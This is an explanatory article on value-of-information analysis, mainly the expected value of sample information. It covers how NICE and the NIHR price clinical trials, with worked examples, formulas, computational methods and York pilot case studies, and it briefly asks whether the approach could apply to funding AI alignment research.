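# Expected value of sample information: how health agencies price research, and whether alignment research could be priced the same way

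## How health agencies decide what to pay for, and where research comes in

The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is an estimate, made before a study starts, of how much its results would improve a decision that someone has to make anyway. Health economists use it to judge whether a proposed clinical trial is worth its cost. It is one of a family of calculations called value of information (VOI) analysis, in which evidence has value if it might change what a decision maker does. That value is the expected gain from deciding with more evidence instead of with present evidence. To estimate the gain, an analyst has to know what the decision is, who makes it, and how they weigh a good outcome against its cost, all of which England's health service has published.

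### Health and money on one scale

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on which treatments to fund. But when a NICE committee recommends a drug in a technology appraisal, regulations oblige the NHS to pay for it, normally within three months. Technology appraisal is one form of health technology assessment (HTA), the formal review of a treatment's effects and costs to help a health system decide whether to pay for it. The committees work from a manual (NICE, 2022) last updated on 31 March 2026.

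A committee that compares a cancer drug with a treatment for back pain needs a common unit of health. NICE uses the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. One QALY is a year in full health, or the equivalent in longer life at lower quality. Analysts give each state of health a weight, called a utility, on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0. They multiply the time a patient spends in each state by its weight and add up the results. Ten years at a weight of 0.6 come to six QALYs, the same as six years in full health.

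The weights come from both patients and the public. Patients fill in a short questionnaire, the EQ-5D, which NICE describes as covering mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Researchers separately ask members of the public how good or bad various states of health would be, and use the replies to convert each patient's answers into a single number. A QALY is therefore partly a measurement and partly a social judgment, and its value can change with the method. In August 2026 NICE adopted a new set of weights, based on a version of the questionnaire with five possible answers per question instead of three. Lamb (2026), writing for the drug industry's trade association, warned in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* that the change could restrict access to some medicines, particularly those that improve patients' lives without lengthening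 them.

The cost-effectiveness threshold is the amount a health system will pay for one extra QALY. For standard appraisals, NICE now uses a range of £25,000 to £35,000, up from £20,000 to £30,000. If a treatment costs less than £25,000 per QALY, a committee normally bases its decision on the cost-effectiveness estimate and whether the treatment is an acceptable use of NHS money. Between £25,000 and £35,000, it looks more closely at other factors, including how certain the estimate is. Above £35,000, the case for the treatment has to be stronger still.

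NICE uses a threshold because the NHS has a fixed budget, so money spent on a new drug comes out of other patients' care. In principle, the threshold should equal the cost of producing one QALY elsewhere in the system. NICE concedes in its manual that it lacks the full information on competing programmes needed to set this figure precisely. Ministers decided on the 2026 increase, which did not come from new information of that kind. In the consultation paper *Changes to NICE regulations*, the government also proposed giving the Secretary of State a power to direct NICE on the standard threshold. NICE's chief executive, Samantha Roberts, said in NICE's announcement that the new figures aim to support the life sciences sector and the wider economy. NICE (2026) still requires committees to consider what each recommendation displaces. The threshold is thus a policy figure with an economic rationale,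 and it is useful for pricing research because it is public and decision-makers use it.

With a threshold in hand, health and money go on one scale. Net benefit is the QALYs gained, multiplied by the threshold, minus the extra cost:

net benefit = (QALYs gained × threshold) − extra cost

In an invented example, patients with a long-term illness live ten years on usual care at a weight of 0.6, which makes 6 QALYs. With a new drug they live the same ten years at 0.65, which makes 6.5. The drug adds £10,000 to the cost of treating each patient. At £25,000 per QALY, the half QALY gained is worth £12,500, so the net benefit is £2,500 per patient. A real analysis would also discount costs and benefits, counting them for less the further off they are.

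*Prioritisation and design of clinical trials* (Heath, Hunink and colleagues, 2021) sets out the same calculation in units of health. Dividing the cost by the threshold and subtracting the result from the QALYs gained gives 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 QALY. This version is in some ways more transparent, because it shows that other patients lose health. The patient on the drug gains 0.5 QALY, patients elsewhere in the NHS lose 0.4, and the difference is the reason to go ahead. In money terms, the net benefit rises to £7,500 at a threshold of £35,000 per QALY and falls to zero at £20,000, the bottom of the old range.

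### How sure is the choice?

Every figure in that sum is an estimate. The trials behind a new drug may have followed a few hundred patients for a couple of years, but the decision affects thousands of patients over their whole lives. Analysts extrapolate from the trials using a decision model, a set of equations that calculates expected QALYs and costs from rates of illness, treatment effects, prices and utilities.

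Probabilistic analysis means running that model many times with inputs drawn from probability distributions. The analyst enters a range of values for how much the drug raises the weight, rather than a single figure such as 0.05, and the values that best fit the evidence are drawn most often. In each run, the computer draws one value for each uncertain input, calculates the net benefit of each treatment, and records which treatment has the highest. After 10,000 runs, the analyst has the average net benefit of each treatment and the number of runs in which each came out ahead. If the new drug has the higher average but usual care came out ahead in 4,000 of the runs, there is a 40% chance that the drug is the wrong choice.

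That 40% is the decision uncertainty, the chance that the option that looks best on current evidence is not the best. NICE requires models to quantify it, and asks for the probability that a treatment is cost-effective at both ends of the threshold range. NICE also prefers committees to take their main estimate from the probabilistic runs, because in most models the inputs interact, so running the model once with average inputs gives a different result from averaging the results of many runs.

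The count is only as reliable as the distributions. NICE tells analysts to base them on evidence and justify them. Where data are lacking, it allows formal expert elicitation, a structured procedure for turning experts' judgments into probability distributions. Some uncertainties are hard to express as a distribution, such as whether the model correctly describes the course of the disease. For those, analysts usually rerun the model under different assumptions and show the committee how much the result changes. NICE also asks which uncertainties further evidence is unlikely to reduce, which matters to anyone considering paying for a study.

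### Two decisions about one drug

Suppose the evidence on the invented drug leaves two possibilities. The drug either works well and gains each patient 0.7 QALYs, or works poorly and gains 0.2. The extra cost is £10,000 in both cases, and the threshold is £25,000.

| True gain per patient | Chance | Net benefit of the drug | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 QALYs | 60% | £7,500 | The drug |
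| 0.2 QALYs | 40% | −£5,000 | Usual care |
| Average: 0.5 QALYs | | £2,500 | The drug |

The NHS should pay for the drug now because its average net benefit is positive, even though there is a 40% chance that this is the wrong choice. Staying with usual care is also an uncertain choice, and on present evidence a worse one. If 1,000 patients a year need treatment and the NHS withholds the drug for four years while it waits for a better trial, it gives up an expected net benefit of £2,500 for each of 4,000 patients, or £10 million in total.

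Whether to pay for more evidence depends instead on how much a wrong decision would lose and whether a study could reveal the mistake. Heath and colleagues describe the value of future research as the chance of choosing wrongly on current evidence, multiplied by the benefit of changing the decision when it is wrong. Here that is 40% of £5,000, or £2,000 per patient. If the results guided treatment for the 10,000 patients who arrive in the decade after the trial, the total would be £20 million before discounting. This is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). No real trial settles a question completely, so the EVSI of any particular trial is lower. But the EVPI is far more than a typical trial in England costs, which is about £1.4 million in public funding, so a trial may be well worth funding even though the drug is the right choice on current evidence.

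A high chance of error does not by itself justify a study. Suppose another drug is equally likely to be £50 better or £40 worse per patient than usual care. Decision uncertainty is 50%, about as high as it can be with two options, but the expected loss is only £20 per patient, or £200,000 across the same 10,000 patients. That is a seventh of the cost of the trial. The same reasoning applies to rejected treatments, so a drug that narrowly fails on average may be a better candidate for research than one that narrowly passes.

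In practice the two decisions affect each other. Once every patient can have a drug on the NHS, fewer may agree to join a trial that could assign them to something else, and NICE's committees have to consider how a recommendation would affect the feasibility of further research. If a medicine could plausibly be cost-effective but the evidence is too uncertain, a committee can recommend managed access. A dedicated fund then pays for the medicine while the company and the NHS collect data for up to five years, after which NICE decides again. A committee can also call for more research before the NHS funds a treatment. It first weighs the benefit to current patients of having the treatment against the benefit to current and future patients of better evidence. This is the trade-off in the example above, although under the manual the committee settles it by judgment.

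### Who pays for trials, and how they choose

NICE can ask for research, but most of the public money for it comes from other bodies. The main funder of health research in the UK is the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), which has an annual budget of £1.3 billion and 17 funding programmes, according to Hammond and Hay (2025), in *Quality and costs of commissioned vs. researcher-led NIHR research*. The NIHR commissions some trials by publishing a specific question that research teams compete to answer, while in researcher-led trials the researchers propose the question themselves. Among 82 randomised trials that ended in 2017 or 2018, the average award was £1.43 million for commissioned trials and £1.35 million for researcher-led ones. Committees judge each researcher-led bid on its own merit, usually without comparing it with other projects.

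The NIHR's instructions to applicants show most clearly what merit means. Under *HTA Clinical Evaluation and Trials*, a 2016 call for proposals, a panel of experts first ranked bids by how much the NHS needed the evidence, and a board then judged scientific rigour. Applicants had to describe how common and severe the health problem was, how much the treatment might help, how uncertain the present evidence was and how their study would reduce that uncertainty. These are very nearly the inputs to a VOI calculation, but the call did not ask anyone to do the calculation. It listed value for money among the criteria, but this meant that the budget should be reasonable for answering the question. The panel judged what the answer would be worth to patients.

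The research questions have come largely from consultation. *Research to meet the needs of the NHS*, a review of 112 trials that the HTA programme had published by March 2011, traced 69% of them to a wide consultation of managers, clinicians, and patient and professional groups. Another 22% came from systematic reviews, which gather and assess all existing studies on a question. Questions also reach the NIHR directly from NICE. Dementia Researcher's *NIHR Research for Patient Benefit* (2026) lists a call from that NIHR programme, closing in February 2027, that has a NICE strand alongside the researcher-led one.

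The usual way of setting a trial's size doesn't involve its value either. According to Heath and colleagues, researchers typically pick a main outcome by expert consensus and decide what difference in it would matter clinically. They then recruit enough patients to keep the risk of a false positive below 5% and the risk of missing a real effect below 10 or 20%. This calculation leaves out the number of people whose treatment might change and the consequences of treating them wrongly, so it can give the same sample size for a trial that could change the care of 100,000 patients as for one that would change nobody's. Heath and colleagues are advocates of the value-based alternative, and panels may well consider these quantities informally.

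Judging trials after they finish is not much easier. Hammond and Hay compared the value for money of commissioned and researcher-led trials mainly by the impact factor of the journal that published the results, which measures how often other researchers cite that journal. Researcher-led trials averaged 111, against 41 for commissioned trials. But a trial in a rarely cited journal could easily be better value if it changes what the NHS pays for. Hammond and Hay acknowledge that commissioned trials may take on harder questions or neglected diseases, and they suggest that future assessments use more direct measures, such as effects on public policy.

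Funders of research on artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar choice with less information. An alignment agenda is a line of research meant to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Funders of these agendas must choose among projects whose results nobody can foresee, and they disagree about how explicit their reasoning should be. Some want an account of how each project would lead to a better outcome, with numbers if possible. Others think such accounts mislead, because the numbers would be guesses and the most useful research often turns out to be useful in ways the researchers did not plan. Health economists have developed a method for a broadly similar problem, and there is a record of what happened when agencies tried it. Does the method apply to alignment research, and if only part of it does, to which kinds of project?

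## The theory: what a study is worth before it is run

Value-of-information analysis comes from statistical decision theory. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer published *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* in 1961 to make the modern theory of utility and subjective probability usable on ordinary sampling problems, such as how many items from a batch to inspect before buying it. For each result an inspection could give, the buyer works out what they would then believe about the batch, what they would do, and how much they could expect to gain. They average those gains, weighting each by the probability of its result, and subtract the gain they could expect from deciding without the inspection. The difference is the most they should pay for the inspection.

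Economists brought this into health care in the 1990s. Bregantini and Thijssen (2013), in *On a simple quickest detection rule for health-care technology assessment*, trace the approach from Raiffa and Schlaifer to two papers by Karl Claxton of the University of York, one from 1996 with a co-author and one from 1999. Claxton's doctoral thesis, *The Value of Clinical Information* (1996), was also about setting research priorities. In the 1999 paper, Claxton also argues that health systems should ignore statistical significance when they decide what to pay for. Health economists and trial statisticians still tend to read the same results differently because of this argument.

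### Adopting a drug on the average

Suppose the best estimate of a new drug's extra net benefit over usual care is £500 per patient. The evidence is thin, so analysts describe their beliefs about the true figure with a normal distribution that has a mean of £500 and a standard deviation of £1,000. This gives about a two-thirds chance that the true figure is between −£500 and £1,500, and a 31% chance that it is below zero, in which case usual care would be the better choice. The drug would fail a conventional significance test, because the mean is only half a standard deviation above zero and passing at the usual 5% level requires nearly two.

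Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, argued that a health system should adopt such a drug anyway. Keeping usual care gives up an expected £500 per patient, or £25 million over 50,000 patients, and has a 69% chance of being the wrong choice. A significance test limits the chance of adopting a useless drug much more tightly than the chance of rejecting a good one. But a lost QALY is worth the same whichever mistake causes it. It also makes no difference which treatment is current practice, as the blog post *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* explains. Claxton concluded that the choice should rest on mean net benefit alone. The spread around the mean matters only for deciding whether to collect more evidence.

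The main reply also came from York, and Claxton helped write it. Separating the two decisions works well if the body that approves a drug can also order research on it, but many such bodies can't. In *Dangerous Omissions*, Griffin, Claxton and colleagues (2006) argued that these agencies shouldn't base their decisions on expected net benefit alone. Griffin and colleagues (2011) explained why in an article of the same title. Approval weakens the incentive to do further research and may undermine the ethical basis for a trial. An agency that can only approve or reject a drug therefore has to count the loss of later evidence against approval.

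Costs that the health system can't recover are a further complication. If a hospital buys equipment for a new surgery that turns out to be worse than the old one, it can't get the money back. In *How Uncertainty Matters Under Risk Neutrality*, Glynn and Lomas (2023) show that even a risk-neutral payer, who cares only about averages, may sensibly wait for research before committing money it can't recover. They add that uncertainty can change the average. If a treatment's cost is very uncertain, it might turn out to be very expensive, and the health service would then have to cut increasingly valuable care to pay for it.

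By 2011 Claxton held that cost-effectiveness is necessary but not sufficient for approval. In *Uncertainty, Evidence and Irrecoverable Costs*, Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2011) studied when NICE should allow a treatment only within research. They found that this restriction can be right even for a treatment with a positive expected net benefit. To win outright approval, a manufacturer therefore has to offer a lower price than the one at which its drug's expected net benefit is zero.

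None of this justifies the significance test. The replies still rank the options by expected net benefit, adding only the effects of approval on later evidence and later costs. How much difference this makes depends on what the evidence would be worth.

### The four measures

NB is the net benefit of an option, E[ ] is the average over whatever is still uncertain, and max is the best of the available options. A decision maker with only present evidence has to choose the option with the highest average net benefit, and so expects max E[NB]. The measures compare this with what the decision maker could expect if they learned something before choosing.

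EVPI is the gain from learning every input exactly and then choosing:

EVPI = E[ max NB ] − max E[ NB ]

The two terms differ only in the order of choosing and averaging. In the first, the decision maker picks the best option for each possible truth, and the analyst then averages the results. In the second, the analyst averages each option's results over the possible truths before the decision maker picks one.

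The expected value of partial perfect information, EVPPI, is the gain from learning only some of the inputs exactly. If φ stands for those inputs and the vertical bar means "given", then

EVPPI = E[ max E[ NB | φ ] ] − max E[ NB ]

No real study gives exact values. It gives data, X, from a limited number of people, and EVSI is the gain from seeing those data before choosing:

EVSI = E[ max E[ NB | X ] ] − max E[ NB ]

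These three are usually worked out per patient. The last measure, the expected net benefit of sampling, or ENBS, brings in the number of patients and the price of the study:

ENBS = (EVSI per patient × effective population) − cost of the study

The effective population is the number of future patients whose treatment the result could change, with later patients given less weight. A study is worth funding if its ENBS is positive, and the best design is the one with the highest ENBS. *Computing the Expected Value of Sample Information Efficiently* (Kunst, Wilson and colleagues, 2020) describes EVSI as the expected reduction in expected loss, which is the same quantity stated in terms of the mistakes a study prevents.

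An older technique, the payback approach, also tried to value studies in advance. Analysts listed a trial's possible results, gave each a probability and estimated how each would affect medical practice. Brennan, Chilcott and colleagues object in *A Two Level Monte Carlo Approach to Calculating Expected Value* that analysts often chose these probabilities arbitrarily. In an EVSI calculation, the probabilities follow from the prior (the distribution describing present beliefs) and from the trial's size and design.

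EVSI can never be negative, because a decision maker is free to ignore a study. Suppose that they would choose the drug today. Whatever the trial finds, they can still choose the drug, and they will switch only if the result makes usual care look better. So for each result, their choice has an expected value at least as high as the drug's would then be. Averaged over all possible results, the drug's expected value is its present mean of £500, because if good news were more likely than bad, the present estimate would already be higher. The decision maker can therefore expect at least £500 on average with the trial. If no possible result would change the choice, the EVSI is exactly zero, however much the study adds to medical knowledge. *Sequential Decisions*, a set of course notes, gives the positive case as a basic theorem: when an experiment is free and its outcome might change the choice,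 waiting for it is strictly better than choosing now.

EVSI can't exceed EVPI either. Someone who already knows the true value of every input would learn nothing more about them from the trial, so on average they choose at least as well as someone who has only the trial's results. By the same reasoning, a study that measures only some inputs can't be worth more than the EVPPI of those inputs.

Both proofs concern averages calculated before the study starts. A particular trial can still mislead by chance and leave patients worse off than if nobody had run it. The proofs also assume that the decision maker combines new and old evidence correctly and acts on the answer.

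### Pricing a trial of the drug

For the drug with the £500 mean, the formulas have an exact solution. Suppose that an estimate will end up somewhere on a normal distribution with mean *m*, which is positive, and standard deviation *s*, and that the decision maker can switch to usual care if it lands below zero. The freedom to switch is worth, on average,

value per patient = *s* × [ *h*(*z*) − *z* × *t*(*z*) ], with *z* = *m* / *s*

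Here *h*(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and *t*(*z*) is the chance that a value drawn from that curve is above *z*. Statisticians call this the unit normal loss formula, and any spreadsheet can compute it.

With perfect information, the estimate equals the true value, so *s* is the full £1,000 and *z* is 0.5. The height is 0.352 and the chance is 0.309, which gives £1,000 × (0.352 − 0.154), or about £198 per patient. For an effective population of 50,000, the EVPI is £9.9 million, which is the most that any study of this drug can be worth.

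An effective population of 50,000 means about 10,700 patients a year for five years, if future years are discounted at 3.5% a year. *Cost-effectiveness of a cardiac output-guided haemodynamic therapy algorithm in high-risk patients*, an economic analysis of a real surgical trial, used the same time span and discount rate, and also assumed a normal distribution to calculate its EVPI.

EVPPI shows which part of the uncertainty is worth removing. Suppose the £1,000 standard deviation has two independent sources: uncertainty about the health gain, valued in money, with a standard deviation of £960, and uncertainty about the drug's effect on hospital costs, with a standard deviation of £280. (Their squares add up to the square of £1,000.) The same formula gives an EVPPI of £9.2 million for the health gain and only £0.2 million for the costs. The uncertainty about costs is more than a quarter as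 large as the uncertainty about health, but it alone would rarely reverse the decision. Even a £1 million study of hospital costs alone would therefore cost more than it was worth.

This is why many analysts start with the ceilings. *Cost-effectiveness of direct surgery versus preoperative octreotide therapy*, a study of treatments for a pituitary tumour, calculated the EVPI first, with EVPPI and EVSI to follow only if the EVPI was high enough that research could be worthwhile.

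For a trial, *s* is smaller, because the trial will move the estimate only part of the way to the truth. How far depends on how much the trial adds to what people already know. Net benefit varies a great deal between individual patients, with a standard deviation of £10,000, since some recover quickly and others spend weeks in hospital. With that much variation, a trial with 200 patients in each arm would measure the average difference to within a standard error of √(2 × £10,000² / 200), which is £1,000. That is exactly the spread of the present beliefs, so present evidence is worth as much as a trial with 200 patients per arm. For a new trial with *n* patients per arm,

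*s* = £1,000 × √( *n* / (*n* + 200) )

With 400 participants per arm, *s* is £816 and *z* is 0.61. The EVSI is then £135 per patient, or £6.7 million for the whole population. A trial costs £1 million to set up and £2,500 per participant, so one with 800 participants costs £3 million, which leaves an ENBS of £3.7 million.

| Patients per arm | Chance that the result changes the decision | EVSI | Cost | ENBS |
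|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 24% | £5.0m | £2.0m | £3.0m |
| 400 | 27% | £6.7m | £3.0m | £3.7m |
| 800 | 29% | £8.1m | £5.0m | £3.1m |
| Perfect information | 31% | £9.9m | | |

The middle trial is the best of the three. Going from 200 to 400 per arm adds about £1.8 million of value and costs £1 million, while going from 400 to 800 adds only £1.3 million and costs £2 million. The optimum is about 430 per arm, but its ENBS is only about £10,000 higher than at 400, so finding the exact size gains little.

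A conventional sample size calculation would call for a much larger trial. Detecting a difference of £500 with the usual error rates of 5% and 20% would take about 6,300 patients in each arm and cost £32 million, more than three times what perfect information is worth. A trial with 400 patients in each arm would be far too small to produce a significant result if the drug really is £500 better, and a reviewer used to power calculations might well reject it for that reason. But the trial is meant to catch the cases where the drug is a good deal worse than it looks. The decision changes only if the trial finds the drug more than £250 per patient worse than usual care, because the earlier evidence would outweigh a smaller loss.

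If the earlier evidence were better, so that the prior had the same £500 mean but a standard deviation of £500 instead of £1,000, EVPI would fall from £9.9 million to £2.1 million. The EVSI of the middle trial would fall from £6.7 million to £0.24 million, less than a tenth of its cost. Because the standard deviation is halved, the earlier evidence would carry as much weight as a trial with 800 patients per arm, instead of 200. A new trial with 400 per arm would then have to find a loss of more than £1,000 per patient to change the decision, and the chance of that is 4%. No trial of any size would pay for itself, since trials with up to 800 patients per arm would be worth less than the £1 million set-up cost, and larger ones would cost more than the EVPI.

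This sensitivity is a serious weakness if the prior is partly a guess. Two experts could agree that the drug is probably worth £500 per patient, disagree by a factor of two about how sure they are, and reach opposite conclusions about whether a £3 million trial is worth running.

### Should patients wait for the trial?

The example also shows how strong the reply to Claxton is. Eckermann and Willan (2007), in *Expected value of information and decision making in HTA*, compare three options for a treatment with a positive but uncertain net benefit. The health system can adopt it without a trial, adopt it and run a trial, or delay adoption and run a trial. If a trial is still possible after approval, adopting this drug and running a trial is the obvious choice, because patients get the drug at once and the trial adds £3.7 million in value.

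Eckermann and Willan show that new evidence is worth less after a treatment has been adopted if reversing the decision is costly, because the evidence then has to be bad enough to justify that cost. If withdrawing the drug would cost the NHS £2 million, the EVSI of the middle trial drops from £6.7 million to £6.2 million. Enforcement may be a bigger problem than money. Claxton and colleagues noted in 2011 that NICE had no credible way to make manufacturers do the research they had promised, since nobody considered it ethical to withdraw a treatment just because the research had not appeared.

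If approval rules out a trial, the NHS can use the rule for irreversible decisions in *The Option Value of Delay in Health Technology Assessment*, which is to wait if the EVSI exceeds the full cost of the information, including what patients lose by going without the treatment. Each patient who waits loses an expected £500, so an ENBS of £3.7 million covers the losses of about 7,500 patients, or some eight months of new patients. Few trials with 800 participants report that quickly, so the NHS should approve the drug now and accept that it may never find out whether that was the right decision.

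The answer changes for a drug closer to breaking even. With a mean of £100 and the same standard deviation of £1,000, the middle trial has an EVSI of £13.9 million, because the decision is much more likely to be wrong. Waiting is also cheaper, at £100 per patient. The same sum would then justify a delay of ten years, provided 50,000 patients still stood to benefit afterwards. Claxton's original rule is therefore a good guide for comfortably cost-effective treatments, but a poor one for marginal treatments when approval would end the research.

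These calculations fix the size of the trial in advance. Bregantini and Thijssen instead model a decision maker who watches the results come in and stops the trial once more evidence isn't worth waiting for. In their case study of robot-assisted prostate surgery, this approach gave patients more QALYs and cost less than a traditional trial.

### Simulating a trial inside the model

Real decision models rarely allow such a neat solution. Brennan and colleagues point out that the normal loss formula is valid only if net benefit has a normal distribution and the study collects data on every uncertain input. A typical model has dozens of inputs, its results are skewed, and a proposed trial would measure only a few of the inputs. For these cases, they set out a method that works for almost any model, now usually known as nested simulation. Take a trial of 100 patients to measure how many respond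 to a drug:

1. Run the ordinary probabilistic analysis on present evidence, and note which treatment has the highest average net benefit.
2. Draw one possible true response rate from the prior, say 60%.
3. Simulate the trial as if that were the truth. By chance, perhaps 57 of the 100 patients respond.
4. Combine this result with the prior to get the posterior, the distribution that describes what people would believe after such a trial.
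5. Run the probabilistic analysis again, drawing the response rate from the posterior and all other inputs from their original distributions. Record the highest average net benefit.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, say 1,000 times. Average the recorded figures and subtract the average net benefit of the treatment chosen in step 1. The difference is the EVSI.

Steps 2 and 3 are separate because a trial's result is uncertain for two reasons. Nobody knows the true response rate, and even if they did, a sample of 100 patients would not match it exactly.

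The calculation is slow because it runs one loop inside another. With 1,000 simulated trials and 1,000 model runs for each, one EVSI figure takes a million runs. If the model follows individual patients through their lives and takes a second per run, that comes to nearly 12 days, and the analyst has to start again for every other sample size. Using fewer runs in step 5 doesn't help much, because the averages become noisy. Picking the highest of several noisy averages favours those that are high by chance, which makes the EVSI too high.

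Step 4 can also be slow, though for some pairs of distributions the update is simple arithmetic. If the prior for the response rate is a beta distribution, the analyst adds the number of responders to one of its two parameters and the number of non-responders to the other. Brennan and colleagues give similar rules for normal, gamma and lognormal distributions. Other cases need Markov chain Monte Carlo, which finds the posterior by a long simulation of its own, and the analyst would have to run it for each of the 1,000 trials. Kunst and colleagues report that EVSI calculations could take weeks or months, and that most analysts therefore stopped at EVPI or EVPPI.

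### Doing it with the runs the analyst already has

Four newer methods avoid most of this work. Kunst and colleagues, 14 researchers who include developers of all four, compared what each method requires. The regression method is the easiest to follow. It starts from the table that any probabilistic analysis produces, in which each row lists the inputs drawn for one run and the net benefit of each treatment.

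For each row, the analyst simulates one trial, using that row's inputs as the truth, and summarises its result as a statistician would summarise the real trial. The analyst then fits a regression curve that predicts the drug's extra net benefit from the trial result. The height of the curve at each simulated result gives the average extra net benefit for that result, which the inner loop of the nested simulation needed a thousand runs of the model to compute. The analyst replaces negative heights with zero, since the decision maker would then choose usual care, and averages the heights across all rows. Subtracting the value of the best choice on present evidence gives the EVSI.

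For the drug in the worked example, the curve would be a straight line. A trial with 400 patients per arm that found no difference would give a predicted net benefit of £167, and the line would cross zero at a result of −£250, where the decision changes. A laptop can fit such a curve to 10,000 rows in seconds. To test another sample size, an analyst simulates a new column and refits the curve, without rerunning the decision model.

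The regression method needs some skill in statistics but no Bayesian updating. It gives wrong answers when the curve has the wrong shape, so Kunst and colleagues recommend plotting the errors to look for patterns the curve has missed. Fitting the curve is harder when the trial has many outcomes that can't be summarised in one or two numbers.

Importance sampling also reuses the same rows. For each simulated trial, it weights every row by how probable the trial's result would be if that row's inputs were true, and the weighted average of net benefit replaces the inner loop. The analyst must write the exact probability formula for the study's data, which is hard for a complicated design. The method also needs a prior EVPPI calculation. With a large trial, a few rows may get nearly all the weight, which makes the average unreliable.

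Moment matching also starts from the EVPPI. The net benefit values behind an EVPPI are more spread out than those a real trial would produce, because a trial leaves some doubt. The method estimates how much spread the trial would produce, shrinks the values to match, and computes the EVSI from the result. To estimate the spread, the analyst simulates a limited number of trials, updates the model's inputs for each, and reruns the model. It is the only one of the four methods that needs new model runs, which may be a problem if the model is very slow. It suits analysts who already know Bayesian software, and it works less well if the shrunken values are distributed differently from those a trial would produce.

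The Gaussian approximation generalises the shortcut in the worked example. The analyst works out how many patients' worth of information the prior for each input contains, as with the 200 per arm above, and uses that number to shrink the input's values towards their average. A regression then converts the shrunken inputs into net benefit. After that, testing another sample size takes almost no computation. The approximation is weakest for small trials and very skewed inputs, and for some study designs the prior's equivalent number of patients is hard to work out.

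All four methods are available in R, a free statistical programming language, and two have online applications. Guidance soon followed in March 2020, when a task force of ISPOR, the main professional society for health economics, published *Value of Information Analytical Methods* (Rothery, Strong and Koffijberg, 2020). The report covers how to compute EVPI, EVPPI, EVSI and ENBS, and how to choose a method that suits the decision.

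Computation can still be a burden in some fields. In *The Last Expectation*, Friedli, Papaioannou and Straub (2026) study engineering decisions, such as whether to reinforce a slope that might collapse, where finding the best action for a single set of measurements can take a lot of computation. Simple random sampling is especially wasteful when few measurements would change the decision. In the drug example with the narrower prior, for instance, only about 40 of every 1,000 simulated trials contribute to the EVSI. Friedli and colleagues tested ways to concentrate the sampling on results that matter, and suitable combinations gave stable estimates with less computation in all three test cases.

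For most health decisions, computing time stopped being the main obstacle some years ago. An analyst who has a probabilistic model can calculate an EVSI in an afternoon. Building the model, finding evidence for its distributions and estimating how many patients the result would affect all take longer. Minimal modelling, which uses a very small model built from figures in the study proposal, can shorten this work. The simulated trial also has to include the missing data and confounding that the real one would have, or the EVSI will be wrong.

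## Case studies: the pilots for NICE and the NHS research programme

By the early 2000s the theory was in place, but few people were using it. *Priority setting for research in health care* (Philips, Claxton and colleagues, 2006) cites a review that found 44 applications across health risk management, 18 of them in medical care. The NHS Health Technology Assessment programme commissioned a pilot from the University of York to find out whether the method could help the programme's panels rank research topics.

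### Topics from the panels' own agenda

Claxton, Ginnelly and colleagues (2004), in *A pilot study on the use of decision theory*, analysed topics that were going through the programme's selection rounds in 2002 and 2003. The topics were screening for age-related macular degeneration (an eye disease that can cause blindness), manual therapy for asthma and for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and low-dose antibiotics for children with repeated urinary infections. None met all of the pilot's selection criteria, but the team built a decision model for each, ran the probabilistic analysis and estimated the value of more evidence within the programme's timetable.

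Each topic took about six weeks of researcher time, spread over 10 to 12 weeks to allow for finding evidence. The panels received a short report on each topic, with estimates of the value of information for different patients and inputs, and members filled in questionnaires about the report.

Most of the lessons concerned work done before any calculation. The people involved had to agree early about which decision the research would inform, and the analysts needed clinical experts at that stage. They also had to say which existing data they would use and how much less weight to give weak studies. A panel can call a topic important without making any of these choices. Claxton and colleagues suggested that the programme start by analysing only some of its topics this way. The panels would see each analysis beside the usual summary of the evidence, and the analysts would revise it in response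 to their objections before the final ranking. Panel members would need training to use the analyses well.

### Six case studies for NICE

NICE had a different use for the method, which was to support the research recommendations that its appraisal committees attach to their guidance. At that time, the committees generally made these recommendations without any formal analysis. In *A Pilot Study of Value of Information Analysis to Support Research Recommendations*, Claxton, Eggington and colleagues (2005) applied the method to five appraisals for which teams at York and Sheffield had already built the models. They added a sixth case, home screening for macular degeneration, because it was the subject of a research recommendation. The main analysis took four weeks.

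The table gives the EVPI for all affected patients and the EVPPI of the inputs that mattered most. Most figures assume a threshold of £30,000 per QALY and a decision that stays relevant for ten years.

| Case study | EVPI | Most valuable inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Home screening for macular degeneration | £6m (better starting sight), £15m (worse) | Quality of life with and without treatment: £3m (better sight) |
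| Anti-clotting drugs called GPAs, for acute coronary syndrome | £171m | Effect of GPAs on deaths: £85m |
| Flu drugs for healthy adults | £67m | Quality of life with flu: £44m |
| Clopidogrel and dipyridamole after a stroke | £865m | Effect on deaths: £780m |
| Liquid-based cytology for cervical screening | £20m | Rate of false alarms: £4m |
| Drugs that slow multiple sclerosis | £86m | Effect of one drug on progression: £14m |

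The pilot's summary gives an EVPI range of £2.8 million to £865 million. The lowest figure is for liquid-based cytology, in which cervical cells are rinsed into a preservative fluid instead of being smeared straight onto a slide. It came from a model built in 2000, which gave an EVPI of £28 per woman for one group of 100,000 women. After NHS pilot sites had tried the technique, the same calculation gave £2.80 per woman, or £280,000 in total. Using QALYs and a lower discount rate raised the EVPI to £7.38 per woman, and counting 360,000 women in each of ten years brought the total to about £20 million.

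The estimate rose about seventyfold after the pilot sites reported. The value per woman rose less than threefold, and the rest of the increase came from counting more women. Claxton and colleagues were unsure which population was right. Hardly any trial would be worth its cost for the smaller population, but a trial of typical cost looks affordable for the larger one.

### From a stroke model to a research recommendation

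The largest figure in the table is for drugs that people take after a stroke to prevent another. Aspirin was the standard choice, at about £3 a year. NICE was appraising clopidogrel, at £460 a year, and slow-release dipyridamole, at £117 a year with or without aspirin.

The York model follows a group of 60-year-olds for 40 years after a first stroke. Each year a patient may have another stroke, die of a vascular cause, die of something else, or have none of these events. Each possibility has a cost and a utility. For each treatment other than aspirin, the model multiplies the risks on aspirin by a relative risk taken from clinical trials. Patients take the new treatment for two years and then go back to aspirin.

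Dipyridamole with aspirin appeared to be the most cost-effective option, at £5,500 to £8,000 for each QALY gained over aspirin alone. That is far below the threshold, but there was only a 53% to 62% chance that it was the best option, and the cost per QALY alone does not show that uncertainty.

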